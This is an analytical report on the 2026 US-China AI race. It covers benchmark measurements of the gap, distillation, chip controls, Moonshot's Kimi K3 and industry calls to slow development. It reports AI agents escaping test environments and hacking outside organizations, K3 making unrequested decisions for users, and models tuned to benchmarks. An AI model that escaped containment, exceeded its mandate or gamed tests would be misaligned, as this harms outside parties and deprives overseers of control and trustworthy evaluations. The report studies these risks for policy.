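Two of CAISI's tests were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a company can tune a model to a well-known test without copying any answers. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both held-out tests. It did even worse on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from a university's online training platform, so the secrecy of the held-out tasks can't fully explain the gap. DeepSeek may be weaker at that kind of work.

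American companies also tend to report higher scores for their models than independent testers find. The research group SPAR (2026) compared 194 company-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The companies' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and the difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant. This is a reason to discount the scores that any company reports for its own models, not just DeepSeek's.

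Outsiders can't inspect the questions in held-out tests, so they have to trust whoever runs them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules, and Secretary Lutnick had used its first evaluation to boast about American dominance. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI likely had a political agenda. It is unclear which result such an agenda would favor, since a long American lead would suggest that American policy is working and a short one would be an argument for tighter controls. CAISI also published a finding unfavorable to American companies. V4 Pro cost less to use on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability. Seven months earlier, the price comparison had favored the American model.

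### Measurements from outside government

Epoch AI, which is independent of both governments, gets a similar answer with a different method. It combines results from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and measures how much earlier an American model first scored higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months.

The longest gap was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. The shortest was four months. By December 2025, the best Chinese models still had not matched OpenAI's o3, released that April. This lag of about eight months was slightly longer than average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek's R1 had nearly ended the American lead.

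China did a little better in 2026. Epoch AI's scores for that spring put Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April, between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released the previous November. By the same method, the lag was about five months. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range runs from just below GPT-5's score to almost that of the best American model on the list, so a lag of eight months and no lag at all are both possible.

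Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. Comparing the two countries is therefore very similar to comparing open and closed models. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026.

The Decoder also pointed to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It shows a fairly constant gap, while CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Measuring the gap in points rather than months can also change the result, because a constant lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

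Leaderboards give the smallest estimates of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", citing a difference of 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, and the top American model had 1,503 points to the top Chinese model's 1,464. In February 2025, R1 had trailed o1 by only 5 points.

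The percentage means very little, because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave the predicted votes unchanged but cut the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. The 39 points are more informative. On the standard chess scale, they mean that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

A point on this scale means almost the same as one on CAISI's, so the contrast between 39 and 460 is real, though the two figures compare different models a month or two apart. Arena's voters mostly ask questions that either model can answer well, and they may not notice a subtle mistake in a hard proof. CAISI's testers gave the models difficult tasks and checked the results. Arena is the better test of which chatbot people like, but a poor guide to which country is closer to a system that can do research or break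 into computers.

Stanford HAI also has doubts about the leaderboard, citing research suggesting that companies can improve a model's ranking by adapting it to Arena. It also cites a review that found that up to 42 percent of the questions in one widely used mathematics benchmark were invalid.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article cites the small gaps found by Bloomberg and Stanford but not the lags of seven or eight months found by Epoch AI and CAISI. Any measurement taken just after a strong Chinese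 release will also make the gap look smaller than it is on average.

| Measurement | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro, spring 2026 | tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | hard tasks in five fields, some not public | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | an index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | people's votes on Arena | 39 points, or 2.7% |
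| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | leaderboard scores | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, after September 2026 | leaderboard scores | about 3% |

SPAR found that the gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Months are the most useful unit for policy, and the best-documented estimates in months, from Epoch AI and CAISI, agree fairly well. The American lead was probably several months in January 2025, much as it was in the spring of 2026. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between the laboratories' internal models could be larger or smaller.

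### Judgments a year later

In January 2026, OpenAI's investigations team played down R1's effect on the race in a short post, "The DeepSeek moment at 1", which NetEase's *OpenAI 内部报告* reproduces in full. The post acknowledges that Chinese models made up ground quickly in 2024 but calls their progress in 2025 "uneven", which it attributes to export controls limiting the computing power available to train and run them. It says the United States still led, especially in science and complex reasoning.

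Ten months earlier, in a letter asking for lighter rules, OpenAI had told the White House that the American lead was narrowing. The company may have changed its mind as evidence came in, and the Epoch AI data support its later view. But both documents also suit a company that wants government help with data centers, since the second presents computing power as America's main advantage.

OpenAI thought China had gained more in how many good models it had and how widely people used them. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open models' share of weekly activity rose from 1.2 percent to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025. According to NetEase's commentary, over half the use of open models was for role-playing, while Anthropic's Claude had more than 60 percent of the programming work. High usage therefore doesn't mean that Chinese models had caught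 up on the hardest tasks.

The post named three questions for 2026:

- whether American models could extend their lead in useful work
- whether China could build enough computing capacity
- whether China could deploy AI at scale

OpenAI also thought another "seismic shock" from China was possible. The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026) linked this to expectations of a new DeepSeek model, but OpenAI thought any surprise could be in hardware.

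Other writers disagreed about what had lasted. Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026) said the "Sputnik Moment" had sputtered, because neither Nvidia nor the expensive American models had collapsed. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) traced much of the past year's progress in open models to R1. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing such models, so it has reason to celebrate them, but download figures support its account. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) reported that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had reached about 700 million by early 2026. R1 had a much larger effect on which models people used than on who had the best one.

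Chinese experts tend to think the gap is small but don't all claim parity. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind. His first figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which the longest lag was 14 months, well before R1. Many Americans had also thought their lead was years long, so part of the shock in January 2025 came from learning that both sides had overestimated the gap.

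Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the state think tank CAICT, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, which fits CAISI's results fairly well. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of the AI company Z.ai, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and basic model design.

### Distillation

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports both views and carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

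Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer explained that this appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it many times.

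Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm promises. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Beijing's January 2026 guidance on AI in manufacturing supports distillation in general, but Beijing doesn't tell companies to copy American models.

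The documents Reuters reviewed show that Chinese researchers use output from American models, but not how much further behind China would be without it. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, which could help explain why V4 Pro did well on familiar tests and worse on others. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, a company that relied on it entirely would always be behind, though possibly by only a few months.

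### Fewer chips from November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile gotten around the chip controls by renting Nvidia processors in data centers abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for such rentals when they would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power.

A week later, people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the first effects were already visible. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It was late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could delay it until 2027. The initial delay began before the rule, which makes it some of the best evidence that distillation matters, but this evidence depends on one anonymous source.

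Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three. If each release was as close to the American frontier as before, the longer interval alone would add about three months to the company's average lag.

Chinese companies have few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips. DW reported in January that one of Huawei's chips had about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's older H100 when running models, and did much worse at training them. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips after President Trump allowed their sale, but Chinese customs officials had reportedly told them not to buy the chips. The Chinese government's wish for self-sufficiency was adding to the shortage that American restrictions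 had created.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives the gloomiest view of the two restrictions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That is only a month more than CAISI's estimate from the spring, so the forecast should alarm only readers who thought the gap had almost closed. Z.ai responded to the shortage with GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. If that is right, scarcity has again pushed a Chinese company toward efficiency, as Brookings argued in 2025 that it would.

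### What the length of the lead does to risk framing

Congress could require American companies to spend three months testing each frontier model for loss of control before release. The tests would use up the whole American lead if Zhang is right about the gap, but would leave five months of it by CAISI's estimate. Two legislators equally worried about loss of control could vote differently on the bill because they had read different benchmarks. The one who believed the lead was shorter would find it easier to treat China as the main danger.

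This calculation probably overstates how much of the American lead a delay would use up. If Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models' answers, holding a model back for three months would slow them too. Officials who blame distillation for the narrow gap therefore have a reason to expect a smaller loss from delay. The argument fails if Chinese progress comes mostly from the companies' own engineering.

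A long lead makes slowing down look less risky, but a government still has to want to. Lutnick took CAISI's first evaluation as a reason to celebrate and keep going. Even when the lead is short, people can still discuss other dangers. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy in July 2026 as at a crossroads because of China's advances. Two months later, with Chinese models still gaining, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both countries were expressing concern about AI's risks.

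## Reactions to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Liu wrote in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) that it had shocked the AI industry and revived the argument, begun with R1, over whether Chinese companies could match American ones with fewer advanced chips. Many Americans drew the same lessons as in January 2025. But by that summer, some of the most powerful people in American AI were also saying that they might lose control of what they were building, and they continued to say so after Kimi K3 was announced.

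### How good K3 was

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) concedes that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 below those two models, but above the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Arena's user votes, K3 came first for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see.

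R1 had shocked people partly because it cost so little. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times as much as R1, and its performance caused most of the alarm. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual estimate that China lagged by six to eight months was out of date and that the gap was now "a matter of weeks".

In his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic accepted that K3 had exceptionally strong scores but suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to well-known benchmarks and somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so Clark had an interest in making this criticism. Government testers soon had evidence from one field that supported him.

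Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI published the results of a joint test of K3's hacking ability on July 23. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

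The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so this shows that K3 could break into small, badly protected systems without human help once given initial access.

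These results don't refute Fedasiuk. UK AISI and CAISI called them preliminary, and K3 could be a few weeks behind in writing web pages but much further behind in hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had also been unusually weak at hacking in CAISI's general comparison that May.

K3 could also be more useful to a criminal than the gap in hacking ability suggests. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

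### What Moonshot disclosed about control

Moonshot listed "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations at the end of its announcement. The company had trained K3 for long, difficult tasks, and warned that when instructions were unclear, the model might "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". It advised users who needed firm boundaries to write stricter instructions.

A model that does more than its users asked for is a mild problem compared with an AI that nobody can stop, and American companies have reported worse. Notably, though, a Chinese developer described this behavior in its own sales material. Stricter instructions are a weak remedy because they rely on the model to follow them.

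Moonshot also wrote that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In another test, K3 built a compiler, which turns code into instructions a chip can run. Clark noted that Moonshot didn't report using such work to train K3, but the kernel work suggests that K3 was already helping its makers in a limited way. AI that helps build AI was one of the main reasons Americans gave that summer for wanting to slow down.

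Moonshot later published K3's weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported. Clark argued that this would change AI policy, because most proposals assume a few companies run the best models on their own computers, where they can check who uses them and block dangerous requests. The makers of an open model can't do either once people have copies.

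### The familiar reactions

David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). He blamed American regulation and called for "permissionless innovation". After DeepSeek released R1, he had blamed Biden's executive order, but by July 2026 that order had been gone for 18 months. If a Chinese company had still nearly caught up, either regulation was not the main problem or the administration Sacks advised had failed to remove it.

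Others also saw Kimi K3 as support for causes they already backed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate and questioned why American companies were spending about a trillion dollars on AI when Chinese ones spent far less.

The White House was much more hostile to Moonshot than it had been to DeepSeek, which Trump had called a positive development. On July 22, six days after Kimi K3's announcement, his technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using a covert platform to distill Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. According to Quartz (2026), he also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Washington bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand,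 "likely" to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. In 2025, similar accusations against DeepSeek had come mainly from a congressional committee, whose report took three months.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious. He said it was too early to know whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

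Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department had begun a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips. Officials had also started preliminary talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that sanctions and such listings were "on the table".

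Washington was unsure whether to restrict Chinese models themselves. Chow described this as one of three open questions, along with how tightly to control foreigners' access to American models and how to get more of the world to use them. Putting a company on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access to its models, according to Axios, though this would be hard to enforce against people who already had the weights. In the post accusing Moonshot, Kratsios also defended open models and ordinary distillation, so he objected more to how the company had supposedly built K3 than to the model's openness.

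Supporters of open models published an open letter defending the models that month. Anthropic did not sign it. According to Willison (2026), the company replied that it had "never advocated for a ban" on open weights, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned that authoritarian governments could build better models than America's. Dario Amodei had taken much the same view of China after R1.

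In China, official coverage was proud but fairly restrained. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) emphasized K3's size and described its overall intelligence as close to that of the leading closed models. The state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). Neither headline had the triumphant tone of Xinhua's articles about breaking an American blockade, but both are routine news items, so they don't establish that nationalist pride had faded since R1.

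Moonshot exhibited K3 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". His staff had presumably prepared the speech before K3 came out, but he made his clearest statement on this danger while China was celebrating one of its best models. That doesn't fit the idea that Chinese leaders worry about AI only when China is behind.

### Calls to slow down

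That summer, AI agents undergoing tests at American companies escaped their restricted environments and attacked outside computer systems. Before that, on June 4, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the movement for a slowdown began before K3 appeared and continued after its release.

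On July 28, the day after Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's weights, AI company employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. A few days later, Willison counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In the letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They feared that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

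Axios compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. The comparison fits a company that thinks it can win safely. It fits less well if the company believes even the winner could lose control of AI, because it would then prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did too. Checking that they had would be difficult, and the signatories wanted tools for doing so. More concern about loss of control can therefore make cooperation easier, even between countries that distrust each other.

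Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a more modest proposal earlier in July. According to Clark, he wanted an American standards body to review frontier models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later by law. Hassabis hoped it would become the starting point for international standards.

By September, the warnings were much blunter. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted all three. On September 4, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI had also urged the companies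 to coordinate a slower pace, according to the New York State Assembly (2026).

Amodei joined them on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because he feared that a more capable group of agents could soon repeat the summer's attacks with catastrophic results. In 2023, he had seen no point in a pause because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought the models were capable enough, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

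Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which makes a company's promises easier to check but does not by itself slow AI progress.

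### How much time a lead can buy

After R1, Amodei had written about China without mentioning loss of control. In September 2026, he wrote about both, arguing that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026).

Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. After 16 months, the Americans have made eight months' progress and the Chinese have made 16, so the two are level. American models are then eight months behind where they would otherwise have been. Slowing down more sharply would use up the lead sooner, but the total delay would be the same:

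longest delay = lead at the start

Even on CAISI's May estimate, the American lead is shorter than the "year or two" that Amodei wanted. On Fedasiuk's estimate, it is almost nothing, though it could be longer if Chinese companies depend on distillation. Amodei therefore needed a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing. He asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, and also to negotiate.

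Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing would never accept an agreement that kept it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also confirm what many Chinese already suspected about the slowdown.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when he discussed China, that the same systems would obey their governments. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and that China could dominate democracies militarily "even if" it avoided them. His claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" those risks is weaker,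 because Hubinger had just written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

### Suspicion in both capitals

Bessent had rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, but they differed on whether losing control of American AI could be just as bad.

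Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The heads of those companies, however, were asking for help to slow down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) also described disagreement within the industry.

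Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said talk of a slowdown was a way to pressure China and keep competitors from catching up. He doubted any company would act on it: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protected investors' interests. Asked about the debate, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

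Amodei gave his Chinese critics good reason for suspicion. In the same essay, he said he wanted to preserve the American lead and asked for tighter chip controls. The American critic Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*, also accused him of promoting an AI cold war. But a wish to contain China doesn't explain why Anthropic's own researchers were quitting or publicly putting the risk of human extinction above 10 percent, since this does little to help an American company compete with Moonshot. The Global Times also quoted two trade researchers and a telecom analyst, none of them a specialist in AI safety. Their remarks are better evidence of how a nationalist newspaper wanted readers to see the slowdown than of what Chinese scientists or leaders thought.

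In November, Amodei proposed a detailed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Sacks, equally suspicious from the other side, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors.

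The charge of regulatory capture is plausible in general. A rich company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also pointed out that OpenAI had worked against mandatory audits in several states while its leaders warned of disaster. The charge fits Amodei's plan less well, because a government with the power to stop risky training would use it first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the plan amounts to capture depends mostly on details such as where the thresholds lie and who appoints the evaluators.

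### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nothing comparable followed R1. An incident channel would be useful if one government lost control of an AI system, because that government could warn the other that the system's actions were not an attack.

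The leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Even if they did agree, a rule about military decisions would not cover other risks, such as a company losing control of a coding agent.

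The Trump administration's framing of AI as a race had hardly weakened. If anything, officials had more use for it, since competition with China was their main argument against the slowdown that powerful people were now demanding. Company leaders, who had earlier treated that competition mostly as a reason to go faster, now treated it as a limit on how far to slow down. Trump and Bessent could discuss guardrails with Beijing while still treating it as a rival in the race. In the same month as the Shenzhen talks, Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips abroad.

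## Whether DeepSeek reduced concern about loss of control

DeepSeek released R1 at around noon in Beijing on January 20, 2025, about 13 hours before Donald Trump took office. Over the following months, American officials spoke less about the dangers of AI. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the new administration's most notable shift from earlier policy was its avoidance of the word "safety". Either R1 or the change of president could explain why officials spoke less about the dangers, and simply comparing 2024 with 2025 can't separate their effects.

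An election can also change what a government says without changing anyone's mind, because different people now speak for it. DeepSeek reduced concern only if it made someone less worried about losing control of AI, or less willing to speak or act on that worry.

### Separating DeepSeek from the election

The Republican promise to repeal Biden's AI order and the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project both came in 2024, so R1 could not have caused them. Vice President Vance's Paris speech, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute and the AI Action Plan all came after R1, so DeepSeek could have influenced them. But they followed a direction that Trump had set in his first week, before the markets fell.

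Most of the reasons officials gave also point to causes other than DeepSeek. David Sacks did cite R1, but he was defending a repeal that had already happened. Sriram Krishnan dismissed worries about artificial general intelligence because he thought it was not close, a reason unrelated to China. In written testimony to Congress in June 2025, Beall (2025) said that the race toward superintelligence "gets less attention" because it has no precedent and people find it hard to grasp. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since politicians choose arguments they expect to persuade others and may leave out the ones that persuaded them.

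Stronger evidence would be someone who worried about loss of control in 2024 and stopped after R1. Dario Amodei left the subject out of his essay on DeepSeek, but according to Transformer, he had already proposed in 2024 that allied democracies build AI quickly while keeping important chips from their rivals. He was using R1 to argue for a policy he already supported. Chuck Schumer is a better candidate because, as Senate minority leader, he had no need to adopt Trump's priorities. His January speeches on DeepSeek were about winning, but only a comparison with his earlier speeches on AI could show whether R1 had changed his mind.

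Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 provides another test of whether Chinese successes make Americans less worried about loss of control, because no election coincided with it. Concern rose sharply that summer, and the people expressing it pointed to what American models had done. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that lawmakers in both parties were making proposals amid fears that developers were losing control of their models, after recent cyber incidents. The *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings*, from Representative Greg Casar's office, cites three cases, unnoticed by Anthropic for months, in which the company's models left a test environment and hacked another organization.

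K3 is also an imperfect test, because these incidents could have hidden a smaller effect in the other direction. But the incidents show that a Chinese success does not stop Americans from worrying when they have fresh evidence of danger at home, and they had much less of that evidence in early 2025.

Competition can still prevent people from acting on their worries. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't. Someone who reasons this way may be extremely worried and still oppose every slowdown. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same argument against a pause.

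R1 strengthened this argument by showing Americans that their lead was short and left little time for caution. DeepSeek probably did little to reduce concern about loss of control in the Trump administration, whose leading officials had shown few signs of worry before. More plausibly, it persuaded people in Washington that precautions had greater downsides than they had thought.

### Liu and Widder's comparison

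Liu and Widder's *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* (2026) is the most relevant study of how people talked about DeepSeek. It compares four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: American government documents, articles on the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Liu and Widder could therefore compare the two governments with each other, and each government with its own public.

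The groups viewed Nvidia's chips differently. American officials saw a means of limiting China's AI development that was being evaded, while Xinhua saw a blockade that had failed. Reddit users were mostly interested in Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but were more sober than Chinese state media, noting that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

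Another theme was the belief that better AI comes from ever more computing power. R1 seemed to count against this belief, since DeepSeek had needed far less computing power than people assumed. Yet Liu and Widder found that neither government gave it up. American officials cited the efficiency of Chinese models as a reason to build data centers and power supplies faster. If they would have drawn the same conclusion from an inefficient Chinese model, they were not learning much from R1.

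The study's remaining theme is openness, the political meaning people give to freely available models. One Xinhua article said Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from open-source work to contributing to it. Sharing a model was therefore a sign of national standing, much like doing without the best American chips.

Liu and Widder think these stories sustain themselves, because talk of a race justifies spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real. Liu and Widder call this "discursive-material articulation". The idea describes the American argument for data centers well and explains why race framing can outlast the event that set it off.

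Liu and Widder organize their comparison around three narratives, none of which is loss of control. This fits the reactions of January 2025, when officials in both countries treated DeepSeek as news about national strength. But the omission is weak evidence that concern had fallen. The texts all date from after R1, so they can't show a change, and people discussing a cheap Chinese model would naturally talk about chips and share prices. The House Select Committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek hardly mentioned loss of control, but the committee heard testimony about it two months later, which suggests it was more interested in the subject than the report indicated.

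### Counting words about risk

The most direct way to measure a change would be to count how often officials mentioned loss of control before and after January 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a count for Congress or for Chinese official texts. Existing studies end before R1's release, begin after it, or describe a single moment.

Siddiqui and colleagues provide the closest thing to a baseline from before DeepSeek's January releases. In 2024, they collected 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and coded each relevant passage by the risk it described. They found at least moderate agreement between the countries on every major category of risk except privacy. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to study what each country was telling its own people, so the agreement is less likely to be mere diplomacy. But they had about twice as many Chinese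 documents as American ones, and they relied on discussion among themselves instead of formally measuring how consistently they coded.

Biden's executive order on AI supplied many of the study's American passages. If someone repeated the study today without the revoked order, American concern would appear to fall. That fall would reflect a real change in policy, but one that resulted from the election rather than from DeepSeek's releases.

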